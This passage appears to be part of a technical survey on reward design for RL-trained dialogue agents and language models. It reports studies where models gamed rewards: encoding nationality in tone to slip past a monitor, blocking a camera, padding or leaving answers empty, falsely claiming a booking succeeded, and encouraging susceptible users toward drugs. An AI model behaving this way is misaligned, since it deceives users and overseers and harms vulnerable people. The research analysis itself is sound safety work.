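the change in the expected score from one utterance to the next. By the time the agent chooses a_t, the subtracted term no longer depends on the choice, so the utterance with the highest turn reward is the one with the highest expected session score. In the two-turn example this is the split that gives the question 8 and flattery 6.

Later rewards only need to average zero. If the question leads to a rating of 10 when the listener opens up and 6 when they don't, each half the time, the question still earns 8, and the second turn earns +2 or −2.

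Klassen's slides reach the same result from the theory of shaping. If the potential is the best achievable expected score from each state, the remaining expected reward under the best policy is zero everywhere, which makes the task easy to learn. A developer who knew this potential would hardly need to train on session scores. In practice the developer has to estimate it, and RUDDER's forecasts are one such estimate.

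For turn-by-turn training, it is enough that the expected future rewards, even if they aren't zero, are the same for every utterance available at that point or rise and fall with the turn reward. Equal shares meet this condition when conversations have equal length, because each share is on average q(s_t, a_t)/T, which ranks utterances correctly. However, the differences between these rewards can be small. In a conversation of 160 turns, a remark that raises the rating by 10 points raises its own reward by only a sixteenth of a point, which a reward model trained on a few hundred noisy ratings can easily miss.

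The theorem also holds only for a particular policy, because q depends on how the speaker continues. Suppose the question leads to an 8 if the speaker follows it up and to a 5 if the speaker changes the subject. If the people in the recordings followed up only one time in four, the average score after a question was 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 5 = 5.75, below the 6 for flattery. The correct split for those speakers favours flattery, even though an agent would score highest by asking and following up.

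Repeated training can fix this. The agent first learns to follow up, because any exact split gives the final turn the right reward. In new conversations its questions then lead to an 8, so a new split of the new scores will favour asking. Arjona-Medina and colleagues adjust the split gradually as the policy learns. For a dialogue agent, repeated training would require people to rate the agent's own conversations at each round. Lee and colleagues trained GELI's reward model once, on conversations between people, so even a perfect split of their scores would value an utterance as if a human speaker would continue the conversation.

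### Gaps that remain with whole-conversation training

A developer could avoid the trouble with ψ by training on whole conversations. The theorems would then apply, but only as far as their assumptions hold, and most of those assumptions don't hold for dialogue agents.

The fit is only approximate. If the sum of the turn rewards were always within ε of a conversation's expected rating, the chosen policy would be at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the sum could overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one by at most ε each. GELI's typical error on test conversations is 13 points. Taking that as ε allows a loss of 26 points, on a scale where about three quarters of the ratings fall between 70 and 100. Some of the 13 points reflects the listener's mood, which no policy can exploit, but ε has to be the largest error in any conversation the agent might produce, and that could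 be far more than 13.

Those conversations also differ from the recordings, so even a perfect fit to every recorded session score might not carry over to them. RUDDER's correction at the end of an episode keeps totals exact for new episodes too, but it needs the actual final score, which is always available in a video game. For a dialogue agent, a person would have to rate every practice conversation to provide it.

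Discounting can also undo an exact split. The turn rewards add up to the session score when they are undiscounted, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues assume γ = 1 for their learning methods, but many training algorithms use a γ a little below 1. At 0.99 per turn, a point earned on the agent's 60th turn is worth about 0.55 of a point earned on the first, so moving credit to an earlier turn increases its value. In the two-turn example, under the split that gives the question 2 and then 6, the question is worth 2 + 6γ and flattery is worth 5 + γ, so flattery scores higher whenever γ is below 0.6. Turn-by-turn training is the extreme case, with γ = 0. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem by including γ in the formula for the bonus. A plain difference of forecasts omits γ, so it still has the problem.

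Both theorems describe the best policy, but developers normally stop training well before they reach it. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* describes the potential's effect during training for agents that keep an estimate, or Q-value, of how much reward will follow each action. An agent that receives potential-based bonuses makes exactly the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but starts with the potential added to its estimates.

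A good potential therefore helps the agent learn faster, while a bad one starts it with wrong value estimates that it has to unlearn. The equivalence does not carry over exactly to language models trained with PPO, but the choice of potential probably still matters, since a KL penalty and a short training run both keep the policy close to where it began and leave little room to unlearn those errors.

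An exact split also preserves any flaw in the session score, so if flattery earns higher ratings than a useful question, flattery remains the highest-scoring policy.

### The case for ignoring later turns

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that ignoring later turns, which has so far looked like a defect, can also protect against multi-step reward hacking. In this kind of hacking, an agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are necessary for the high reward.

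A dialogue agent might, for example, make a listener doubt their friends and then console the listener. Suppose the unsettling remark earns −1 and the consolation earns 10, for a session score of 9. Whole-conversation training values the remark at 9, above both the useful question and flattery. Turn-by-turn training on these rewards values it at −1, so it does not reinforce the remark.

The useful question with rewards of 2 and 6 has the same shape, a poor turn followed by a good one, and turn-by-turn training discards it as well. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a second component. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the agent chooses the action that maximises

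r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the approval of an overseer, a person or a model, who estimates how much the action will help later. The overseer might approve of the useful question and disapprove of the unsettling remark. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer at the time. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards when it chooses an action. It still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by making a bad action look good.

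Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA were compared in three constructed settings, with exactly the same rewards at each step. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The agent trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code. These results come from ten training runs for each method.

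In another setting, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

The ordinarily trained agent learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally, but stressed how little disposable income an English teacher with identical finances had left. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities, this agent's decisions got much worse. The swap made no difference to the agent trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

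The remaining setting was a small grid world in which the agent earns a point by pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so it could score with both. With MONA, the agent pushed in one box, as intended. Noisy approval made the agent less reliable, but planning a few steps ahead could make up for this without leading it to block the camera again.

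Only the grid world involved more than two steps, and none of the three settings was a conversation. The experiments show that myopic training can remove multi-step schemes known to exist, but not how often dialogue agents would learn such schemes. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not stop sycophancy, because a flattering reply earns its reward in a single step. In January 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and offered it as preparation for more capable ones.

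### Turn rewards that depend on the ending

MONA's protection requires that the approval not depend on what actually happened after the action. Split session scores do not meet this condition because they depend on those later events.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this condition in the loan setting. They replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of playing out the episode. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from the agent's summary, and the quality of that decision became the summary's reward. Training was still myopic, and the agent could not coordinate with its later self because the frozen copy never changed. The agent still learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen copy responded to tone and the scheme could now earn reward in a single step.

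The same happens with the unsettling remark. Under the split that turn-by-turn training needs, the remark immediately earns the full expected session score of 9, while the question earns 8 and flattery 6, so the agent learns to unsettle people. A split with zero expected future rewards gives turn-by-turn training the same incentives as whole-conversation training, for both good and bad strategies. If the developer uses another split, the agent may not learn the scheme, but whether it learns to ask the useful question then depends on an arbitrary ψ.

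Farquhar and colleagues rank possible sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is an overseer who predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves of an action if it would help. At the other extreme, the overseer observes the real outcome and repeats the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning, which leaves no benefit. GELI falls in between. Its session scores depend on how real conversations ended, but these were recorded conversations between people, so an unsettling remark earns credit only if the speakers tended to follow such remarks with something that made up for them. This limits what the agent can exploit, much as the frozen copy did in the loan setting, where that limit was not enough.

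Sotopia-RL depends on outcomes more openly, since GPT-4o assigns credit in hindsight. Yu and colleagues found that with hindsight, the trained agent reached a goal score of 7.81, compared with 6.76 for the starting policy. When GPT-4o saw only the dialogue up to each utterance, the trained agent reached 6.69, no better than the starting policy. They also point out that a misleading claim can secure a better result in a negotiation. Dividing credit by contribution to the result would favor such a claim, though GPT-4o may sometimes mark it down anyway.

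The version without hindsight is close to MONA, and on these figures the agent learned nothing useful from it. This is evidence that MONA's protection can limit learning. It does not show that hindsight produced better conversations, because a GPT-4o judge also supplied the goal scores, and MONA is expected to score lower on the measured reward even when its true quality is higher. Settling the question would require human ratings of both agents, ideally in scenarios where a scheme over several turns can raise the judge's score.

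For sycophancy, hindsight may even be the safer choice. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Liang and others to show raters a simulated outcome before they judge a reply, so that they are less likely to favor a flattering answer with bad consequences. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to judge without outcomes and address sycophancy by other means, because they are concerned about systems that can plan in ways people do not understand. A developer whose agent flatters people today could reasonably choose to show raters the outcomes.

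## Shortcuts that come from adding up local rewards

In whole-conversation training, an agent maximises the sum of its turn rewards, so it can increase its total by adding turns with positive rewards. A typical CANDOR rating comes to roughly half a point per turn when spread over its conversation. Suppose an agent adds ten turns of filler and the reward model gives each a below-average 0.4 points. The agent gains 4 points, even if the filler would not have changed the listener's rating.

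An exact split would prevent this. If the filler leaves the rating unchanged, the turn rewards must still add up to the same total, so the 4 points would have to be subtracted elsewhere in the conversation. Padding increases the total reward only when the sum of the turn rewards differs from the score, so the gain is part of Σr − Ŝ, the error that splitting adds.

### Scoring turns before the length is known

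A reward model has to score each utterance without knowing how long the conversation will last. Suppose that half of the recorded conversations have 100 turns and half have 200, that every listener gave a rating of 78, and that the first 100 turns look the same in both groups. Dividing each rating equally among the turns gives 0.78 points per turn in the short conversations and 0.39 in the long ones. The model cannot tell the groups apart during the first 100 turns, so it learns the average, 0.585, for those turns and 0.39 for the rest. Its scores add up to 58.5 points for a short conversation and 97.5 for a long one. An agent can therefore gain 39 points by talking until turn 200, even though listeners rated both lengths the same.

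Least squares avoids the problem here because it fits the totals, giving the first 100 turns a combined 78 points and the later turns nothing. RRD, the sampling method behind GELI, gives an intermediate result because it penalises differences between turn rewards. If each half of the conversation has a single reward level and the sample size is 32, minimising the RRD loss gives 74.4 points to the first 100 turns and 5.5 to the next 100. Pushing turn rewards towards equality therefore also rewards length. A real reward model might do better, since it takes the history as input and may detect that a conversation is effectively over. But people seldom add 50 turns of filler to a conversation, so recordings contain little evidence of how that affects ratings.

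The zero point of the scale also matters when the agent controls the length of the conversation. Adding a constant c to every turn reward adds cT to the total for T turns. If all conversations have the same length, this shifts every total equally and doesn't change their ranking. If lengths vary, a positive c favours long conversations and a negative c favours short ones. A developer could subtract the average rating from every session score before splitting it, so that a typical turn earns about zero. Filler would then earn little, but an agent in a conversation that was going badly would expect negative rewards and would do best to end it, even though the listener might need patience at that point.

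Some ways of combining local scores inherently favour short outputs. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) tried ranking solutions to maths problems by the product of the probabilities that each step is correct. Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding their logarithms, which are never above zero, so an extra step can lower the score but never raise it.

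### Which agents can add turns

GELI and Sotopia-RL train on single utterances that follow fixed histories. The agent cannot add turns during training, so a filler remark competes only with other remarks for the same turn. An agent that trains by talking with a live or simulated partner, and is rewarded for the whole conversation, can learn to prolong it. Fixed histories protect less when each word or segment earns a reward, because the agent can then add rewards to the sum by lengthening a single utterance.

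Language models learn to add filler when extra text raises their reward. *Chart-RVR* (2025) describes models that were trained to reason about charts with a bonus for longer reasoning. Some added blank lines or repeated the same step, and training could get stuck on this behavior. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model named the emotions in a video, and the scoring method ignored synonyms. Each additional emotion word could match the right answer and carried no penalty, so the model wrote long lists of them.

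*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar case with written critiques. Rewarding a model for covering the points in human critiques led it to write too many points. A measure that also penalised irrelevant points worked for longer, but eventually the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. None of these experiments added up turn rewards, but in each of them extra text could earn reward with little penalty.

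### Thinking without solving

The most direct test of summation comes from mathematics. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model with 7 billion parameters on PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human judgements of single solution steps. At finding the first mistake in a solution, it scored slightly higher than any process reward model in ProcessBench's original evaluation. They then used it to train several Qwen2.5 language models on about 8,000 competition problems.

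In one of their examples, the model's solution goes wrong. The model first explains its method in three steps, which earn 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. It then calculates for six steps, which earn 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. The rewards add up to 2.54, but the model would have earned 2.71 if it had stopped after explaining its method.

With later rewards included, the three explanatory steps get values of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while every calculating step gets a negative value. Training therefore makes explaining more likely and calculating less likely, and the trained model learned to describe how it would solve a problem without solving it. In one response, it computed nothing and instead wrote seven headed steps about simplifying a trigonometric sum, ending with the instruction to compute the final value.

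A plan is hard to get wrong, so each piece of it gets nearly full marks, and adding more pieces raises the total reward. A dialogue agent could raise its total the same way by repeatedly offering to help and asking what the listener would like to discuss, without ever helping.

Both runs with summed rewards collapsed at training step 25. By step 80 their average accuracy on five benchmarks was around 30%, compared with 39.5% for the untrained model. One run also received a reward of 1 for each correct final answer on a tenth of the problems. This did not prevent the collapse, perhaps because the process rewards were much larger. The wrong solution in the example received 2.54 points for its steps.

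### Taking the minimum instead

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, in a method they call PURE. Let w be the step with the lowest reward. The credit for step t is

G_t = r_w if t ≤ w, and G_t = 0 if t > w.

Every step up to the worst one shares its reward, and later steps get nothing. Developers already ranked finished solutions by their weakest step, because one mistake can ruin a proof. In practice PURE multiplies each reward by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

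r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/τ).

A small τ puts nearly all the weight on the lowest reward, so extra planning can no longer make up for a wrong calculation. At τ = 0.1, the value used in training, the nine rewards in the example combine to about −0.66, close to the lowest reward of −0.70.

With the minimum rule, training on process rewards alone remained stable until about step 270. Then the process reward rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. For the best saved version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Cheng and colleagues report an average accuracy of 49.3%, but their five benchmark scores average 48.3%, the same as training on true answers alone. Models that used process rewards still needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

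Adding true answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. PURE's scores on this test move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that it has 40 problems and that the gain was nine correct answers. The average on the other four benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points. The two other base models also did best with the mixture, by 2 to 3 points, so true answers probably help, but by less than the rise in the overall average suggests.

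True answers did not always prevent a collapse either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards, training with the same mixture broke down at step 365, five steps after long, repetitive solutions with correct final answers appeared. They tried treating such solutions as wrong when a program detected the repetition, but the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the program could not detect.

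### One giant step and empty replies

Two other hacks in the PURE experiments reduced the number of steps in a response. One came from the baseline, a typical reward that training subtracts so that only better-than-usual responses become more likely. Cheng and colleagues first subtracted the average reward per step at every step. For a response with total reward R and n steps, and an average of b per step, this leaves

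R − nb.

If R is 0.6 and a baseline b of 0.1 is subtracted for each step, a response with three steps keeps 0.3 and one with six steps keeps nothing. The reward model treated a blank line as the start of a new step, so the language model stopped using blank lines and wrote its whole solution as one step. Cheng and colleagues fixed this with a baseline that does not depend on the number of steps. In a conversation, subtracting an average for every turn would favour a few long turns over many short ones.

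Training with process rewards alone eventually led to replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to no text at all. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score doesn't depend on whether anything follows. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error, so it can score well as a step even though it doesn't answer the problem.

The minimum rule probably makes such replies more attractive. Adding a step to a response can lower its minimum score but never raise it, so the rule stops rewarding padding but starts rewarding leaving things out. If step scores were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected minimum would be 0.5 for a one-step response and 0.1 for a nine-step response.

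### Averages and step counts

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, ran into both kinds of shortcut with rewards that no person had labelled. One language model checked every step of a solution 16 times, and the majority verdict became the step's label. A second model learned from these labels to judge each step in writing and then give a verdict on the whole solution. One of the rewards they built from its output was

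0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y,

where k of the n steps were judged correct and y is 1 if the overall verdict was positive.

This reward averages the step scores, so adding steps does not automatically raise it, but adding correct trivial steps dilutes a mistake. One wrong step in 19 gives 0.947, and one in 39 gives 0.974. During training, the solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39, as the model used separate steps for remarks such as noting that a number was written in base b. The longer solution also contained a new error, listing 14 among the divisors greater than 16, which could lower the step average by at most 1/39.

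The extra steps add only about 0.01 to the combined reward. But the training algorithm compares 16 solutions to the same problem and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. When all 16 receive the same overall verdict, only the step averages differ, and the division magnifies small differences. This may explain why such a weak incentive doubled the number of steps. The resulting model was the least accurate of those trained with the four reward schemes.

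Step counts also grew under a scheme that based its reward on the overall verdict and gave no credit to steps whose individual judgements disagreed with that verdict. Rahman and colleagues found that the reward model identified few mistakes in very long solutions. The added length made the reward model less reliable, which would be a problem whether or not step rewards were summed.

Under another scheme, models put the entire solution into one step. The scheme divides each step's +1 or −1 by the number of steps K, subtracts a group average μ from each step, and adds up the results. The subtraction penalises extra steps, just as PURE's first baseline did, because it happens K times and leaves a flawless solution with 1 − Kμ before rescaling. Rahman and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the division, because a single correct step gets a full point while each of many steps gets a fraction.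 However, the fractions in a flawless solution add up to 1 whatever its length.

Rahman and colleagues also saw models attempt the assigned problem and then add an unrelated one that they could solve. In one case, where the right answer was 204, the model answered 2.5, then multiplied a small matrix by −½, and received full marks. This happened both with a reward for the overall verdict alone and with a reward model that did not judge steps at all, so splitting the reward was not the cause. Rahman and colleagues dealt with it by requiring a single final answer with nothing after it.

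### Different labels, different hacks

Gadetsky and colleagues trained two reward models on the same PRM800K solutions, one with human step labels and the other with labels that needed no human judgement. The second set of labels came from the probabilities a language model assigned to a step being correct or incorrect, which indicated where the first mistake was likely to be. The researchers then used both reward models to supply rewards for training with PURE's minimum rule.

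With human labels, the policy Qwen2.5-7B began producing empty or nearly empty replies after about 30 iterations. With the unsupervised reward model, it learned after about 100 iterations to write one sensible opening step and stop. When asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it stated the two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, but solved neither, and the reward model scored this reply 0.99.

The two reward models differed in both training method and labels. To separate the effects of these differences, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third reward model with the ordinary supervised method on labels produced by the unsupervised one. With this third model, the empty replies disappeared and the policy wrote a complete solution as one long step. They conclude that the type of hack depends mainly on the pattern of the labels. The evidence for this is fairly good for empty replies, though it comes from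 one policy model. It is weaker for the other behaviour, because an unfinished opening is quite different from a full solution without blank lines, and only the unfinished opening leaves the question unanswered.

These experiments also qualify two of PURE's findings. Cheng and colleagues considered hacking inevitable when training relies on a process reward model alone. Gadetsky and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on unsupervised rewards for the full 532 iterations and saw no sign of hacking, although it might have appeared with longer training. They also found that providing true answers for a tenth of the data did not reliably delay hacking. In one run, hacking began earlier with the answers than without them. Differences in the reward models and the learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues had halved the learning rate for training on process rewards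 alone.

### The minimum rule in a conversation

A wrong step in a proof can invalidate everything after it, but an awkward remark seldom ruins the rest of a conversation. Suppose five turns earn 3, 3, −1, 3 and 3 points. Their sum is 11 and their minimum is −1. Five bland turns worth 0.5 each sum to only 2.5, but their minimum is 0.5, so they score higher under the minimum rule. Training with this rule would give an agent an incentive to avoid jokes, disagreement and difficult questions.

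The rule also gives no credit to turns after the worst one. If an agent makes a clumsy joke and then apologises well, the apology earns nothing, so the agent would not learn to repair a conversation. The friendly turns before the joke also share the blame for it. Since the minimum is not the session score, the guarantees for an exact split no longer apply.

A larger τ would soften the rule but bring back dilution, because as τ grows, PURE's weights become equal and the combined reward approaches the average of the turn rewards. A developer could also keep the minimum only for failures that later pleasantness should not make up for, such as cruel remarks or dangerous advice, and use the session score for everything else.

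*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a failed solution at its first mistake and penalises only what comes from that point on. The formula also allows positive credit for the correct part, but Han and colleagues set this to zero because a model that was going to fail anyway could collect more credit by making that part longer. Cliff improved on standard training by about 7% across 12 settings in mathematics and coding. Applying it to conversation would require people to agree on where a conversation first went wrong. Even in mathematics, two open models that were given a correct solution for comparison placed the first mistake, on average, three to four sentences away from where human experts did.

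Mixing in true outcomes would require far more labels for conversations. PURE needed only about 800 answers because a program can check any number of new solutions against the same answer, but each new conversation needs its own rating. At PURE's scale of 512 responses per training step, rating a tenth of them for 500 steps would mean rating about 25,600 conversations, more than 15 times as many as CANDOR contains.

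### From step rewards to split session scores

The process reward models in these experiments learned from judgements of single steps, made by people or language models. Nothing in their training tied the sum of the step rewards to an overall score. A reward model fitted to session scores is trained to match that sum to the score, so it should resist padding better in conversations that resemble the recordings. The collapse at step 25 therefore does not show whether or how quickly a dialogue agent would fail.

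The arithmetic has the same effects whatever the source of the rewards. A positive amount per turn favours longer conversations, subtracting a fixed positive average from every turn favours shorter ones, and averaging lets easy turns hide a bad one. These effects occur only if the agent can change the number of turns.

The shortcut of thinking without solving only partly applies to split session scores. If local rewards are summed, an agent can gain reward by repeating any kind of turn that reliably scores above zero, but whether splitting a session score produces such turns depends on the data and the reward model.

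Whether empty replies earn reward depends on what the reward model takes into account. Dialogue reward models such as GELI's score an utterance based on the conversation so far, so a warm goodbye might score well however early it came. Under the minimum rule, an early goodbye would also remove the risk of a lower-scoring turn later. With summed positive rewards, an early goodbye would lose the points from all later turns, so the agent would have reason to keep the listener talking.

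## Smiles, sentiment and other cues used as turn rewards

A session score gives little information about how much each turn contributed, so developers often reward individual turns using a cue, such as a smile, the sentiment or length of the listener's reply, or a language model's estimate of which remarks mattered.

The developer has to assume that the cue tracks the rating. Lee and colleagues chose smiles because earlier research had linked listeners' facial expressions to their perception of the conversation, but they say the relation between such reactions and the overall rating is understudied. Turn rewards can add up to the correct session score and still credit the wrong turns, so fitting that score does not test the assumption.

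### How a cue parts from the rating

Suppose people who enjoyed a conversation tend to end it with a warm goodbye, which makes the listener smile. An agent trained on smiles can then change this pattern.

```
In the recorded conversations

  enjoyable conversation ---> high session score
            |
            +---> warm goodbye ---> smile

After training on smiles

  enjoyable conversation ---> high session score

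  reward for smiles ---> warm goodbye ---> smile
```

In the recordings, good conversations lead to both smiles and high scores, so a smile predicts a high score. The trained agent says goodbye warmly whether or not the conversation went well. Listeners may still smile, but their smiles no longer show how the conversation went. If the goodbye comes too early and disappoints the listener, it even lowers the score.

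Suppose the cue for a turn is c = v + e, where v is what the turn really contributes and e is everything else that affects the cue. If v and e are independent and equally variable in the recordings, c has a correlation of 0.71 with v, and each extra point of c goes with an average of half a point of v. An agent that learns to raise e by 4 points gains 4 points of reward. Extrapolating from the recordings would suggest that v rose by 2 points, but v has not changed.

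Using a reward model to predict the cue from text adds another possible failure, because the agent may find words that the model wrongly predicts will produce a smile. A more accurate reward model can fix this error, but smiles would still be an imperfect measure of the conversation's quality.

### Rewarding the next reply

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on several such cues, including the sentiment of people's messages and the length of the conversation. They collected conversations with more than 40 dialogue models, trained new agents on this fixed collection, and then put the agents online to talk with people. They point out that an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated reward tends to pick one whose reward it has overestimated. The agent can't correct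 this mistake without new conversations during training.

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of how different cues change an agent's behaviour. They used 3.1 million utterances by BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta, and the users' replies. For each cue, they labelled a chatbot utterance good or bad by the next human message, for instance by whether that message had at least 20 words. They then trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation up to and including the utterance. For each new reply, BlenderBot wrote 20 candidates and the classifier picked one.

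Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones. The net preference below is the percentage of comparisons that the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-3.5 judged the other properties on 200 replies for each cue.

| What counted as a good turn | Net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
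| User replied at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Reply of 20 or more words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Reply of 5 or more words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| 5 or more words, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 or more words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| 5 or more words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Pang and colleagues conclude that cues based on conversation length tend to make the chatbot more controversial or unfriendly, while positive sentiment and joy have the opposite effect. They suggest that the chatbot provokes people into answering. The label for length does not distinguish a long tirade from an interested reply.

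The evidence is stronger for the improvement than for the harm. If we treat the replies as independent samples, the fall in controversial replies from 17% to 8.5% is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.01). The rise in controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% just misses the usual 0.05 threshold (p ≈ 0.06), and the rise in unfriendly replies from 9% to 12.5% amounts to only seven replies. GPT-3.5's judgements matched the researchers' own in only a little over 90% of cases, an error rate about as large as several of the differences.

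Crowdworkers preferred the replies chosen to draw a long answer by the widest margin, although more of those replies were unfriendly. A cue can therefore improve the average reply while making a minority worse. Reducing controversial replies is not always an improvement. Pang and colleagues note that avoiding controversy may prevent serious discussion, such as sharing anger at an injustice.

All of the cues made the chatbot seek information more often, since questions are an easy way to get a user to reply with at least five words. For three of the cues, including joy, off-topic chatbot replies that sought information rose from 3% to 8%. Requiring a joyful reply from the user reduced provocation, but the chatbot could still earn rewards by asking off-topic questions.

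Pang and colleagues also tried labels based on more than the next message, such as the number of words the user would write in the rest of the conversation. They dropped these labels because the classifiers' accuracy stayed below 60%, where guessing would give 50%, and kept only labels based on the next message. A developer who needs a learnable turn reward will tend to make the same choice, even though a session score is meant to reflect the whole conversation.

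These changes came from mild optimisation. Picking the best of 20 candidates gives a policy whose KL divergence from the original is at most log 20 − 19/20, or about 2. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, and Pang and colleagues expected that it might need protection against reward gaming.

### Training on hearts from real users

Two years later, Meta trained on users' reactions and tested the result on its public assistant (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Users could attach a heart to any reply, and did so for about one reply in a thousand. A reward model learned to predict these hearts from a million examples. Meta then trained 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. Helpfulness and safety had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or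 0.3.

In a live test with about a million prompts for each version, the strongest weight raised the rate of hearts by 28% (confidence interval roughly 19% to 37%) and the moderate one raised it by 9.7% (roughly 1% to 19%). These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though the same user may send many.

The trained models sounded more cheerful and also said goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the moderate weight and 2.8% with the strong one. Both models asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. When a user typed gibberish, the most strongly trained model sometimes said goodbye at every turn.

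This happened because people often give a heart to close a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The diagram shows the same pattern with a smile instead of a heart. The direction of the shortcut also depended on the cue, since Pang and colleagues' cues rewarded asking questions to prolong a conversation, while hearts rewarded ending it.

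Goodbyes probably account for little of the gain in hearts. If goodbyes kept their doubled rate, the additional ones would raise the overall rate of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% gain must have come from something else, and Han and colleagues think the warmer tone is the main cause. The warmer tone may be a real improvement or a less obvious shortcut, and counting hearts cannot show which.

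The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none trained directly on hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. Users also sent more hearts after training, as it predicted, but the assistant's helpfulness score fell by 4% with the moderate weight and 16% with the strong one. Han and colleagues say in their introduction that training increased hearts by up to 28% while keeping the models helpful and safe, but their figures do not support this for the version trained with the strong weight.

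They had chosen hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return in the second week. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. This link too may have a common cause, since people who like the assistant may both give hearts and come back. In that case, training it to collect hearts would not necessarily bring anyone back.

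A written reply can show more precisely what went wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message to assign credit to individual tokens. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer, gets something else and complains. Training then moves the original policy, token by token, towards how the model would have answered had it seen the complaint. The reward therefore depends on what the user said, not only on whether the user sounded pleased. The method still relies on the model to interpret the complaint. If a user objects to a correct answer and the model accepts the objection, the same training would teach it to give in.

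### Approval in the moment and sycophancy

Rewarding each reply for immediate approval is likely to encourage sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. Agreement usually pleases people immediately, while the harm it causes comes later or outside the conversation. If a model tells a user that a risky investment is a brilliant idea, the user may smile at the reply and lose money the next year. Even a session score collected after half an hour would come too early to reflect that loss.

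In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with previous safety training, on approval and disapproval from users simulated by other language models. Each conversation had only one or two steps.

In one setting, the agent tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. The simulated users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the agent learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved when the agent supported it, so the agent began to encourage them.

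Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in this second setting susceptible and had the rest reward sound advice. The agent learned to recognise the susceptible users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible. Because so few users were affected, an average over all conversations would barely change.

The experiment shows that a small group of users can be enough to produce such behaviour, but not how many real people would reward it, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to do so. It also covers only short conversations. When Williams and colleagues tried to optimise over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm.

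The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 made a real product more sycophantic, but the cause is less certain. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

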